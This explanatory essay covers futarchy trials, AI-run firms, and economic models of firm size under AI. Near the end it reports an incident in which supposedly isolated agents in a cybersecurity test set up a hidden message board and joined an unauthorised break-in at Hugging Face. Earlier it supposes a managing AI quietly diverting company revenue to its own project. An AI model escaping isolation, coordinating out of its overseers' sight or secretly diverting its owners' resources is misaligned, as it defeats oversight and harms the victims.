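*Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) gives the general rule that each option has its own market and the organiser cancels the trades in all but one of them.

Suppose a city is considering molten-salt cooling for its centre. Its owners want the highest rent after costs, and a contract pays $1 for every $10 million of net rent next year. The contract trades at $52 in the "build" market and at $49 in the "don't build" market. The traders therefore expect $520 million with the new cooling and $490 million without it, so the city builds. Anyone who paid $49 in the "don't build" market gets it back. If net rent is $540 million, each "build" contract pays $54, so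 a trader who bought at $52 gains $2 and the seller loses $2. Engineers who know that the salt will corrode the pipes can profit by selling at $52, and their sales lower the estimate before the city decides.

### Trials in 2025 and 2026

Most trials so far have involved cryptocurrency projects, which have a public token price that can serve as the measure. MetaDAO runs such markets for start-ups on the Solana blockchain. According to Bankless' *the beauty of futarchy*, a proposal passes there if the project's token has an average price over time at least 3 percent higher in the "pass" market than in the "fail" market. The city's cooling would pass by this rule, since $52 is about 6 percent above $49. Traders once approved destroying some of MetaDAO's tokens against its team's wishes, and they let the fund mtnCapital close and refund its investors.

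Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* counted at least a dozen teams with proposals in MetaDAO's markets. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counted six new ventures in that quarter, compared with one in each earlier quarter. But DefiLlama attributes only about $356 of MetaDAO's $217,000 in fees for the latest quarter to the decision markets themselves, though fees are an imperfect guide to trading volume.

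The most informative trial took place at Optimism, a blockchain network, between March and June 2025. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* compares a group of traders with the network's usual grants council. Each side picked five of 22 projects to receive 100,000 of the network's tokens, aiming for the largest increase in users' deposits. After the organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, 430 forecasters made 5,898 trades with play money. Deposits in the traders' projects grew by about $32.5 million more than in the council's. Most of this difference came from one project, which the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five. The traders also picked the project that performed worst among both sides' choices.

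The traders expected their five winners to gain $239 million in total, but the actual gain was about $31 million. Optimism suspects that people exaggerated because they were using play money and had no real money at stake, and that some projects may have tried to influence the outcome. A ranking can be useful even if all its numbers are inflated, but the traders and the council each picked only three projects that the other didn't, so luck could easily explain the result. One council participant complained that the council had seen little more than names on a spreadsheet. Optimism replied that the council had been free to run its usual process.

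The organisers made a much bolder claim in *InfoFi Domain*, that the traders had achieved 219 times as much growth per token as the council. The ratio is so large because the council's figure was close to zero, at 28 cents per token compared with the traders' $61.50. One more point for the council's sixth choice would have removed most of the traders' advantage.

The trial also left out half of a proper decision market. Forecasters had to estimate how much each project would grow if it received a grant, according to Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, but not how much it would grow without one. A project that was going to grow anyway could therefore win a grant that made no difference.

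Later trials may be more convincing. The Uniswap Foundation announced a parallel experiment with real money. In *PIP-72*, Velora Growth Committee and Futarchy.fi proposed a non-binding pilot with $50,000 to support trading. Outside cryptocurrency, Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* describes a plan to use conditional markets to pick student research projects.

### Whether the higher price marks the better policy

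A decision market estimates what will happen if a city adopts a policy. The city needs to know what the policy would cause, and the two can differ because adoption can itself be a sign of good or bad conditions. The blogger Dynomight considers this a basic flaw, and Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* discusses an experiment based on one of Dynomight's examples. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B has a 59 percent chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Traders bet on each coin landing heads, and the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price. A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is.

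B starts out slightly worse than A, but traders bid its price far above A's because a bet on B counts only if B is sure to win. If B turns out to be the tails coin, nobody will choose it, and the traders will get their money back.

Prices in this experiment were right by the time the market closed. They can stay wrong if the organiser might stop the market at any moment and is equally likely to do so before or after the truth comes out. A bet on B then counts in the 50 percent of cases in which the market stops early and the 29.5 percent in which it stops later and B turns out to be the heads coin, or 79.5 percent in total. The bet pays out in 59 percent of cases, so it is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or 74 cents, and B beats A at 60 cents. If B's chance of heads were only 45 percent, B would still win at 62 cents, so the market would choose a much worse coin whenever it stopped early.

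Hanson accepts that these prices mislead, but says they do so only when the decision depends on something someone learns after traders set the price. He proposes letting insiders trade and announcing when the decision will be made. If the timing is uncertain, the market should also offer "wait" as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he adds that a government could reject 5 percent of approved proposals at random to get a fair estimate of outcomes without the change, but he concedes that the estimate with the change might still be biased.

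These precautions suit routine decisions on a fixed date. They are less reliable in an emergency, when traders know different things and learn from the decision itself. If a city tends to approve emergency cooling only when many traders expect its computers to overheat, approval suggests that overheating is likely. The price under "approve" may therefore be lower than the price under "refuse", even if the cooling would help.

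### Profitable mistakes, thin markets and the choice of measure

Even a trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a bad one, a result that *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) credits to Othman and Sandholm. Suppose option A is worth $60 and trades at $59, while option B is worth $50 and trades at $30. Each purchase raises the price by $1. A trader who knows the true values can buy one contract in A and make $1. Or she can buy 30 contracts in B, which raises its price to $60 and makes the city choose it over A. She pays $1,335 for contracts worth $1,500 and makes $165.

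Other informed traders could stop her by selling B or buying A, so the trick works best where few people trade. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a more general solution, in which the city chooses at random but gives options with better forecasts a much higher probability. With suitable payments, traders then earn the most by forecasting honestly. The city must be willing to sometimes choose an option that looks worse.

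Many decisions would attract few traders. The essay *where are all the decision markets* argues that only employees, advisers and a few competitors know enough to bet on a company's strategy, and that the company would have to open its books to attract anyone else. Public events attract traders more easily, since far more people follow interest rates than would follow a dispute over cooling pipes. In a study covered by Fortune (2026), Diercks, Katz and Wright found that the leading forecast on the betting exchange Kalshi was right on the day before every Federal Reserve meeting they examined.

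The essay suggests that AI forecasters could make small markets cheaper to start. Copyable workers could also help keep a firm's private files secret, since a copy might read them, trade on them and then stop running. But a thousand copies of one analyst share her blind spots, so a useful market would need analysts from several clans.

Thin markets are also easier to manipulate. A supplier that expects to make $10 million from the new cooling could afford to lose several million pushing up the "build" price. The usual reply is that an inflated price attracts informed traders, who profit by selling. But they need enough money to keep selling, and a $50,000 pool like the one proposed for Velora would offer little resistance. In an emulation city, the largest clans might be able to outspend all the informed traders.

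Futarchy can also fail because its measure of success is badly chosen. The Optimism traders' favourite project was Rocket Pool, which they expected to gain $59 million. Its recorded gain was zero, apparently because people confused deposits of its token across the network with deposits in its own system. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises a political version of the problem, in which a handful of people may set the question and the values behind it, even if the voters then approve. Owners who measured a city's success by its rent would replace contented tenants with a clan that paid more. If residents chose the measure by vote, the city would again have to decide whether a thousand slow copies get a thousand votes.

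### Better government and larger organisations

Hanson expects futarchy to make organisations larger. In *Futarchy Futurism*, he argues that large organisations suffer from bad decisions, so better governance would remove some of the disadvantages of size. Public bodies and charities might take on more of society's work, and nations might form bigger alliances or even a world government. He imagines such a government using futarchy to pursue a widely shared long-term goal, which might be enough to keep civilisation from collapsing.

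A reader commenting on the essay gives another reason to expect centralisation, which is that big decisions attract more trading, so large organisations get better advice than small ones. Suppose a good market costs $50,000 to run and improves the result of a decision by 1 percent. It would break even on a $5 million decision and earn the organisation $9.95 million on a $1 billion decision. The reader adds that any organisation would find it harder to keep a unique culture, because being different would mean getting worse advice.

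This is in some tension with *The Age of Em*. Hanson's scenario has many competing firms and cities partly because large organisations are hard to manage. He thought a new management method might let firms merge into a few, and futarchy could be part of that method. It would also serve any goal its owners chose, so a clan that wanted to control an industry could use it to find out which mergers would help most.

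Some limits on size would remain under futarchy. Hanson thinks it is better at stopping a few large mistakes than at preventing slow decline through many small decisions, so a giant firm could still be badly managed day to day. The markets also need traders who can bet against the leadership without fear of punishment. Under a world government, traders would have no other country to trade from and no outside court to make the government pay what it owed them.

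Auctions give the city's owners more direct control over how many tenants they have. Many spectrum auctions cap how much one bidder can buy, and Chile limits how many districts one school-meal supplier can serve. A city that allowed no clan more than a tenth of its space would need at least ten clans to fill it. The owners would have to turn down higher bids to enforce the cap, and check that the winning bidders were not fronts for the same clan.

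## The fully automated firm: copies of one manager

A cap on how much of a city one bidder can take matters most if firms want to grow far beyond their present size. *What fully automated firms will look like* (Patel 2025) describes companies that probably would. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast, developed the scenario with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who also wrote *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*. The workers in the scenario are descendants of today's language models rather than emulations, and they can do basically anything a person can. Patel was only 25 percent sure that the scenario roughly describes how such firms will work.

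### Copying, merging and reproducing a firm

Patel's main example is Google. Today it has to find and train every engineer, but an automated Google could run a million copies of the AI equivalents of its best engineers, with their judgement and tacit knowledge intact. It could also copy a small team that had worked well and put the copies on a thousand projects at once, as Hanson's firms do with teams of emulations.

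Patel expects copying to change management even more. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees. Copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every software change and handle every negotiation. Patel concludes that such a firm would have no *principal-agent problem*, the losses that arise when a person acting for someone else has different aims or information.

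The copies would also pool what they learn. Pichai knows his company mostly through meetings and filtered reports, but Patel's firm has a central mind, "mega-Sundar", which sends out smaller, specialised copies and absorbs their experience. The copies could send it written summaries or their internal numerical representations, or the firm could alter the central model's weights to store a particular lesson. Patel expects almost no miscommunication, though he suggests in a footnote that copies might still benefit from exchanging discrete symbols, because having to compress a thought can turn it into an insight. Hanson's firms could not combine experience in this way, because nobody can merge two emulations.

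The central mind would get far more computing power than any worker. Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on it, which would let the mind simulate, for instance, how American regulators would respond if Google bought eBay. This spending favours large firms, because one plan can serve a company of any size. If better planning were worth 5 percent of revenue, a firm would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to break even on the $100 billion.

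Automated firms might also reproduce. The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, points out that evolution needs variation, selection and replication, and that companies have only the first two. Companies differ and fail, but a new division may have none of its parent's strengths, because a company consists of people and nobody can copy them. Patel thinks AI firms could escape this limit. An investor who admired one founder of hardware companies could start 100 firms in different industries, giving each $100 million and copies of that founder's AI equivalent. Good management would then spread as easily as good software. All 100 firms might still have the same owner, so having many companies would not guarantee many independent powers.

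### Coase and the size of firms

Patel asks why a firm that can copy any worker it needs would ever pay another firm's markup, and why other firms would exist at all. The economist Ronald Coase asked much the same about ordinary companies in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). He started from the costs of using a market, where a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate a contract for each job, and specify in advance what the supplier should do. An employer avoids much of this with a single contract, under which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. The worker then moves to another department because the boss tells him to, even if wages are no higher there.

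One big firm doesn't do everything because management gets harder with size. Each extra task costs more to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and machines. Labour and materials may also become more expensive for a larger firm. A firm therefore grows until

cost of organising one more task inside = cost of buying it outside.

It will stop earlier if another firm can organise the task more cheaply.

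Suppose that buying a task outside costs $100 in searching and contracting, and that organising a firm's first task costs one cent, its second two cents, and so on. The firm stops at 10,000 tasks, because organising the next one would cost more than buying it. If copies of one manager reduce the increase to a hundredth of a cent per task, the firm grows to a million tasks. But AI could also make markets cheaper to use. If software agents can find a supplier and agree a contract for $1, the firm shrinks back to 10,000 tasks.

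Patel expects firms to become much larger because exact copies can communicate more easily and reliably than almost anyone else. Séb Krier, who leads policy work on advanced AI at Google DeepMind, is more interested in easier bargaining between separate parties. He discusses a world where agents constantly barter on people's behalf in *Seb Krier on AGI, the Coasean Singularity, and EDM*, a Justified Posteriors podcast interview in which he speaks for himself. Such agents could keep small firms in business even if large ones became much easier to run.

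The price of computing would also slow a growing firm. Trammell and Korinek estimate that a million AI engineers would need about a tenth of the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026, and Google would have to outbid everyone else who wanted them.

### One AI for a country's economy

Coase's limit on firm size depends on management getting harder as a firm grows. Wei Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that human-level AI would remove most of the reasons it gets harder. Many industries already favour large companies, which can spread fixed costs over more sales. But the cost of coordinating people grows faster than their number, and eventually cancels the advantage. Dai attributes most of that cost to people having different aims. Employees shirk, managers spend time monitoring them, and people withhold information that might hurt their own interests. If all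 the workers were AIs that tried to do what the chief executive wanted, they could ask one another for information and expect honest answers.

A company like this could also profit by combining monopolies from different industries. Suppose one firm has a monopoly on a chip that costs $20 to make, and another has one on the robots that use it. Each robot needs one chip and has no other costs. Buyers would take 100 robots at a price of zero, and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. The chipmaker maximizes its profit by charging $60 per chip, and the robot maker then maximizes its own by charging $80 per robot and selling 20. Together they earn $1,200. If they merge and the chip division supplies chips at cost, the most profitable price for a robot falls to $60. The merged company sells 40 robots and earns $1,600, so both the company and its customers gain.

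Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI should not control everything. He thought some countries would probably notice this, nationalise all their productive resources, and put them under a single AI that answered to a leader or a small group. Those countries could then outcompete those that refused.

He expected AI organisations to grow larger than Shulman's superorganisms, because copies of one AI could probably specialise without losing their common aims. That would not hold if learning on the job caused their values to drift.

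### Objections to Dai's argument

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, discussed the argument with Dai while summarising it for a newsletter. He found it compelling, provided developers can make AI systems that reliably serve particular people, but he doubted that differing aims were the main problem in large companies. When he worked at such companies, he agreed with their goals but found their plans too large and complex to understand easily. Explaining the full plan to every worker might be very expensive even if they all wanted it to succeed.

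Dai replied that a company could run each division almost like a separate firm, a model he took from Hanson. The chief executive would step in only when coordination clearly helped, for example by setting internal prices at cost. Shah became more convinced that differing aims cause most of the waste. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that minds with perfectly matched values could still coordinate poorly.

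Shah also expected the law to prevent any company from taking over the economy, as it already stops monopolies from merging. Dai thought countries limit the size of companies partly because giant ones are inefficient, so they would have less reason to if giants became efficient. He conceded that people who feared concentrated power would still press for limits. Shah was more worried that governments could centralise the economy themselves, especially if voters could no longer effectively control them.

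*Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives regulators a larger part. In it, automated firms drift towards huge conglomerates because the biggest companies have the most data on which management practices work. Regulators then break up the monopolies, more readily than in the past because a break-up usually sacrifices less efficiency. That smaller loss is plausible when a regulator splits a company into competitors and gives each one the same management software, but less plausible when the parts supply one another. Separating the chip and robot divisions, for example, would bring back the $80 robot. Competitors that all used copies of one manager might also keep prices high without communicating, since each could predict what the others would do.

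Shah and Dai also disagreed about how strongly countries compete. A company that wastes money may go bankrupt, but Shah asked what would make a less efficient country disappear if nobody attacked it. Dai answered that it would gradually lose bargaining power and its share of the world's resources. He recalled that many people in the West supported central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform their own, though he admitted that the episode is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. His case is much stronger if countries are preparing for war, and Shah agreed that military competition would push them towards centralisation.

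Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, pointed out a narrower limit to the argument in a 2021 discussion of automated companies. Dai's savings require workers to serve a common goal. Two companies that each maximise their own profit don't have a common goal, even though their goals are similar. They would still charge each other monopoly prices and haggle over shared investments, and a company that gave away its discoveries would lose to one that sold them. Automation therefore gives separately owned companies no new reason to act as one, although it may make them more eager to merge or buy one another.

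Dai suggested in an earlier post that different AIs might combine their *utility functions*, the numerical values they assign to outcomes, and then pursue the result together. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong forum post, doubts this because future AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine. It compares AIs reading each other's source code to people trying to cooperate by reading each other's brain scans. Copies of one system avoid the problem because they start with the same aims. Systems from rival developers would need contracts or much better tools for inspecting minds.

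### Profit and loss as an outside test

Patel doubts that one company would inevitably absorb the whole economy, for a reason he takes from Gwern. Companies already do a great deal of central planning, and Gwern expects them to do more. Retailers and technology firms use software to solve planning problems with millions of variables. But companies plan around internal measures, such as the number of daily users, which may drift away from what customers will pay for. Profit and bankruptcy correct this drift, though slowly and crudely, since a bankruptcy follows from billions of decisions and doesn't show which of them were wrong. They are valuable because a company can't improve the result just by changing its own measures.

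Gwern illustrates the idea with AI agents that DeepMind trained to play capture the flag. Within each match, the agents learned quickly from points for attacks and captured flags. But an agent could collect many points while its team lost, so DeepMind periodically replaced losing agents with altered copies of more successful ones. Wins were too infrequent to teach the agents every move, but selecting for them kept the agents from pursuing points for their own sake. Competition between companies checks their internal plans in the same way.

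A company that owned everything could try to run such tests internally. When Shah objected that its divisions would survive or fail together, Dai answered that each could keep separate accounts and that head office could close the ones that lost money. Shah was picturing each division as a monopoly in its field, with nothing to replace it.

Internal pricing can also make waste harder to detect. In the robot example, the merged company gains because its chip division sells at cost, so the division's own accounts always show zero profit. If careless management raises the cost of a chip to $30, the internal price rises to $30 and the division still breaks even. The company's total profit falls from $1,600 to $1,225, but head office can't easily tell whether anyone could still make the chip for $20 unless somebody else is making chips.

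Head office could set up several chip divisions with different methods and let them compete. Patel similarly suggests giving more capital and computing power to departments that perform well. This would restore much of the test, but the company would lose some of its savings from scale, and the central mind would still decide what counted as good performance. A national monopoly could compare its costs with foreign prices, but a company that owned the world's whole economy would have no outside prices to use.

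Gwern does not say how many firms the test requires, and two or three rivals might be enough to expose a badly run company. He also thinks planning can and should replace more of the market as planning improves, though never all of it while internal measures differ from the real goal. If companies become software that copies itself exactly, the best ones could evolve quickly and spread into many industries, so a market that tests companies more effectively might end up with fewer of them.

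### Owners who know less than their manager

Patel makes one large exception to his claim about the principal-agent problem. Copies with common aims may work together perfectly, but shareholders still have to know whether those aims match their own. Patel expects this to become harder, because the managing AI would know everything happening in the company while the shareholders would know about as little as they do now.

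Owners learn some of what is going on in their companies because human employees quarrel, leak documents and resign. A participant in the discussion with Dai quoted Bostrom's point in *Superintelligence* that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire or bribe. That would protect the company's secrets from rivals, but the owners would also have no one inside the company to ask about what it was doing.

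Profit would give shareholders only a rough check on the AI managing their company. If the managing AI of a company with $2 trillion in annual revenue diverted 1 percent of it to its own project, it would have $20 billion a year to spend. Shareholders could easily mistake the loss for a slightly weak year. They would be more likely to notice if similar companies were earning more, or if they could hire an auditing AI from a different developer. Both safeguards depend on the company having independent rivals, so owners who let their firm take over its whole industry would find it harder to control their manager.

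### Trading or merging

Patel's central mind and Dai's single controller both assume that AI systems can act as one unit on a vast scale. Krier doubts this. In *Séb Krier* (2025), a set of notes on the blog Marginal Revolution that he calls half-baked, he argues that a single genius model can't do everything because computing costs money and a *context window*, the amount of material a model can consider at once, is finite. He thinks most innovations come from cooperation within organisations and competition in markets, so further gains from AI would depend heavily on how people organise many agents, including the rules those agents follow and how they settle conflicts. In another post, reproduced in New Savanna's *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), he accepts that AI is alien, but only in the way that a stock market or a government office is.

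Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel thinks Krier has mistaken a human limitation for a general fact about intelligence. In *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, he argues that people need prices and contracts because they learn slowly and can't share what is in their heads. AIs might copy a skill as easily as a file. He also points out that the leading general models are best at almost every task AI can do well and usually overtake specialised systems within months. He asks why such minds would remain separate enough to need trade.

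Several readers replied that copying knowledge between AIs may be harder than it sounds. If two copies keep adjusting their weights as they work, they may become incompatible, so one can't directly take a skill from the other. Training one model on everything may cause *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new lessons overwrite old ones. Sharing written notes avoids both problems until the receiver's context window is full. Another reader compared a borrowed skill to borrowed software, which someone still has to fit into the existing system and check for anything harmful.

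If the central mind in Patel's Google could consider at most a million words at once and all 30,000 managers reported to it, each report could average only 33 words. The firm could add layers of copies to summarise other copies' reports, but the central mind would then depend on filtered reports, as Pichai does now.

Gietelink Oldenziel answered that most knowledge compresses well. People become competent at most jobs within six months to three years, and much of what they learn is general skill that an AI would already have. The rest is mostly who the clients and colleagues are and what they want, which an AI could load when needed. This reply is convincing for individual jobs but less so for managing a whole company, where a decision may depend on details from thousands of jobs at once. One reader thought the dispute depended on whether important new contexts appear at least as fast as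 models gain the capacity to learn them, and guessed that they always will.

These replies make it likely that AI workers will keep specialising, but specialists don't need separate owners. A hospital employs both surgeons and accountants, who don't trade with each other. Krier's case for markets therefore needs a reason why specialised copies would belong to different companies.

Secrecy could be one reason. Patel expects data and other intellectual property to become a company's main advantage once anyone can copy skilled labour. General Motors could run AI engineers as good as Tesla's, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data behind it, without stealing them. If both companies hired copies of the same AI, those copies might be able to share everything they knew, but their employers would forbid it. Knowledge would then stay dispersed, as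 it does in formal models of firm size, while the companies remained separate. If one company bought the other, the copies could pool their files immediately.

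## Two formal models of firm size when knowledge can be copied

If two companies can merge and immediately pool everything their workers know, dispersed knowledge gives them little reason to stay apart. The economist Friedrich Hayek's case against central planning assumed that knowledge can't be pooled this way. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner had argued that a planning board with enough information could run an economy by setting prices and production targets. Hayek replied in 1945 that no board could get that information. Much of it is what he called "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to leave half empty or which warehouse has spare stock. People often can't put such knowledge into words, and it may be out of date by the time it reaches the centre. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions.

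In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask what happens to this conclusion if AI makes local knowledge as easy to move as a file. They treat this as a question of whether headquarters or local managers own the assets that the managers use.

### Who should own the cafés

Their model uses the property-rights theory of the firm, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. The theory assumes that contracts are *incomplete*. They can't cover everything that might happen, so partners have to bargain later over what they have produced together. The owner of an asset can refuse to let the others use it, which gets her a larger share. Because she expects that share, she puts in more effort beforehand. Ownership should therefore go to the person whose extra effort would add the most value.

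In the model, two managers each run a café, and a headquarters can direct both. The managers can't work with each other without headquarters. The three parties first agree on who owns the cafés. Each then makes an effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they produce together and divide the proceeds by the *Shapley value*, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the parties could join.

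Headquarters and the two managers can join in six orders. In three of them, a given manager joins before headquarters and adds only what she can produce alone. In one she joins after headquarters but before the other manager, and in two she joins last. Suppose an extra hour of her effort adds $60 when she works with headquarters and they have only her café. It adds λ × $60 if they can use both cafés together, where λ is the gain from joint direction. It adds α × $60 if she works alone in a café she owns, where α is the share of the value she can realise by herself.

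When everyone takes part, her reward doesn't depend on who owns the cafés. The rest of her reward for the hour is

if headquarters owns both cafés: (1/6) × λ × $60,

if each manager owns her café: (1/6) × $60 + (1/2) × α × $60.

The last term is missing under central ownership because she has no café to work in alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

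λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, a manager who owns her café gets $10 + $6 = $16 for the hour. Under central ownership she gets $10 × λ, which is more than $16 if λ is above 1.6. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so if λ is above 1.6, everyone works harder under central ownership and it is the better arrangement. Central ownership may still be better when λ is below 1.6, if the effort of headquarters matters enough.

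In this model, all three parties end up cooperating whoever owns the cafés, so coordination doesn't require central ownership. Central ownership only changes how hard people work before they bargain.

### Knowledge that moves with the asset

Now suppose that a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and that she can't pass this knowledge on. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning both cafés, because when it works with only one manager, it can't use the other's café. Its incentive is the same whoever owns them. The factor λ disappears from each manager's reward, which falls to $10 under central ownership and remains $16 if she owns her café. The managers should therefore own the cafés however large λ is, which is Hayek's conclusion.

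If AI can extract the managers' knowledge, headquarters can own both each café and the knowledge needed to run it. The condition λ > 1 + 3α then applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give the example of a shopkeeper who once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream. Walmart's head office can now learn such preferences from its sales data.

Nobody has to write the knowledge down to copy it. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that machines also contain knowledge that can't be put into words, but that copying a model's weights transfers it. Headquarters could likewise copy an emulated manager without understanding what she had learned about the neighbourhood.

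The model allows knowledge to move but not to be copied. Every asset has exactly one owner, so a manager who hands over her knowledge no longer has it. In reality she could keep a copy and take it to a rival chain with a café across the street, but the model leaves this out because it has only one headquarters. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do note that knowledge could also move outwards from headquarters. If the cafés could get it, they might manage on their own.

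The property-rights theory also fits human managers better than copies. In the theory, it matters who owns a café because a manager holds back effort when she expects to lose part of the gain. A copy that wanted whatever headquarters wanted would make the effort anyway, so neither owner would be preferable in the model. Chatterji and colleagues similarly expect opportunism to matter less once machines carry out most transactions, and think economists would have to reconsider the theory.

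### How much one headquarters can handle

Hayek's other objection was that no single mind could process all the knowledge even if it had it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add this to a larger version of the model, with N managers and a headquarters that can handle only K of their assets. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α at 0.2, central ownership is justified only if λ exceeds 1.2 when headquarters can handle all the cafés, 2.4 when it can handle 50, and 12 when it can handle ten. Better AI raises K and so makes central ownership easier to justify. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, whereas the AI models of 2025 could already take in hundreds of pages at once.

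The formula assumes that λ is the same for every combination of assets, which the paper acknowledges is a strong assumption. Two cafés that share a supplier might gain a lot from being managed together, but a café and a shipyard would gain almost nothing. The model therefore supports large chains better than a single owner of everything.

### Reasons to stay decentralised

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on the model, Goldfarb agrees that it "appropriately highlights the possibility" of centralised power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against it. People may keep an advantage in dexterity, in reading faces, and in rare cases with little data, such as an unusual disease on a scan, though Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect this advantage to shrink. Even if AI made every decision, communication delays would favour making some of them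 locally. A drone in combat may have to react within milliseconds, and a rover on Mars can't wait minutes for instructions from Earth. Contracts between AI systems would also be incomplete, so a local system might need authority to deal with surprises. Laws on mergers, privacy and professional licences can keep decisions dispersed even where centralising them would be cheaper, and many people will want a human judge.

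Some of these are reasons to make decisions locally, but not reasons to have local owners. The rover, for example, acts on its own but belongs to a space agency on Earth. Merger law, however, directly limits what one owner can buy.

Knowledge that quickly goes out of date is another obstacle. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that a large firm has more old systems that depend on one another, so the cost of keeping them all up to date grows faster than the firm does. AI would then enlarge firms in fields where knowledge is stable and favour small firms where it changes fast, such as in medicine, law and software. This is plausible for companies that have to rebuild their software by hand, but less convincing for a firm that can retrain one worker and replace every copy with the new version.

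### Evidence on concentration

Retailers centralised decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to head office by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. According to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. The share of retail spending that went to retailers with fewer than 100 employees fell from more than half in 1982 to about a quarter by 2017. Across American private industry, the top four firms' share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s, and firms that invest heavily in information technology have grown more.

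These figures fit the model's predictions but are a weak test of them. Most of the change happened before AI could capture anyone's unspoken knowledge. Most of the rise in national retail concentration since 1990 came from chains expanding into new areas, which can leave each town with as many competing shops as before. A market in which four firms hold 40 percent is also far from one controlled by a single firm.

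### Competence and coordination

Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, leave bargaining aside and ask how large a firm should be. The three researchers, all at Google DeepMind, distinguish competence, which is skill at tasks such as coding and writing, from coordination, which is how well agents work together as their number grows. In their main example, a firm with m workers, human or AI, produces

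output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1),

where L is the team's competence, y its average coordination, and φ the gain from dividing up the work, which they set at 1.75. The middle factor rises quickly as a small firm grows and then levels off just below six. If y is below one, the last factor falls as the firm grows, because everyone has more colleagues to keep up with. At a coordination of 0.75, this halves output per worker in a firm of 15 and quarters it in a firm of 255.

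Output per worker is highest when the gain from dividing the work a little further just equals the extra cost of coordination. The best size is

m = φ/(1 − y) − 1.

The formula gives a firm of six workers when coordination is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95, and 174 when it is 0.99. Competence doesn't appear in the formula, so doubling everybody's skill doubles the firm's output without making it larger. A much smarter AI that was no better at working with its copies would therefore make firms more productive but no bigger.

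A team's competence also depends on how its members' skills fit together. In the example, a coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer scores the reverse. Imas and colleagues combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either skill is low, so each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 at each task and has a competence of 5. An AI that scored 4 at both would beat each person alone but do worse than the team, if the two coordinated equally well. Copies of one AI can't gain this way by teaming up, because they all have the same strengths and weaknesses.

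### What changes when coordination passes one

When coordination is above one, the last factor in the formula grows with the firm instead of shrinking, so the firm has no best size. At 1.25, the factor doubles output per worker in a firm of 15 and quadruples it in a firm of 255. Coordination among people stays below one because their attention is limited, details get lost when work changes hands, and everyone has private aims. Copies of one AI might avoid all three problems, as Dai and Patel argued less formally.

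When coordination y is below one, a market that becomes ten times as large ends up with about ten times as many firms, and each firm's share shrinks towards zero. When y is above one, a single firm produces almost all the output in a very large market, because the cost of producing a large output Q grows only as Q^(1/y). At y = 1.25, ten times the output costs 6.3 times as much, and two equal firms would together spend 15 percent more than one firm producing the same total. At y = 1.01, they would spend only 0.7 percent more. The threshold is therefore sharp in a limitless market, but just above it, a small transport cost or a slight difference between products could allow several firms to survive.

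Firms that employ both people and AI may start to grow rapidly before AI reaches the threshold. If the AI is the better coordinator, improving it makes the firm larger. A larger firm depends more on coordination, so it replaces more people with AI, which lets it grow again. If people are still better at coordinating, growth gives the firm a reason to keep them. Well above the threshold, the giant firm still supplies the whole market but eventually needs fewer agents, because each agent produces more and demand is limited.

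Today's AI agents seem to be far below one. Imas and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of 0.48 to 0.68, though it leaves out the value of finishing a job sooner. With φ at 1.75, that estimate implies that the best AI team would have two to five copies. Imas and colleagues also cite a study in which groups of AI agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks. Start-ups built around AI employ about 25 percent fewer people than similar firms, as the model would predict for AI that is skilled but poor at coordinating. This doesn't contradict the evidence from retailing, because Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mostly measure firms by sales.

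A single number for coordination also may not show what the agents are coordinating on. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity test set up their own message board, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues count this as a failure of coordination, though from the agents' side it looks more like successful coordination on something their owner hadn't asked for.

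### Human employers and wages

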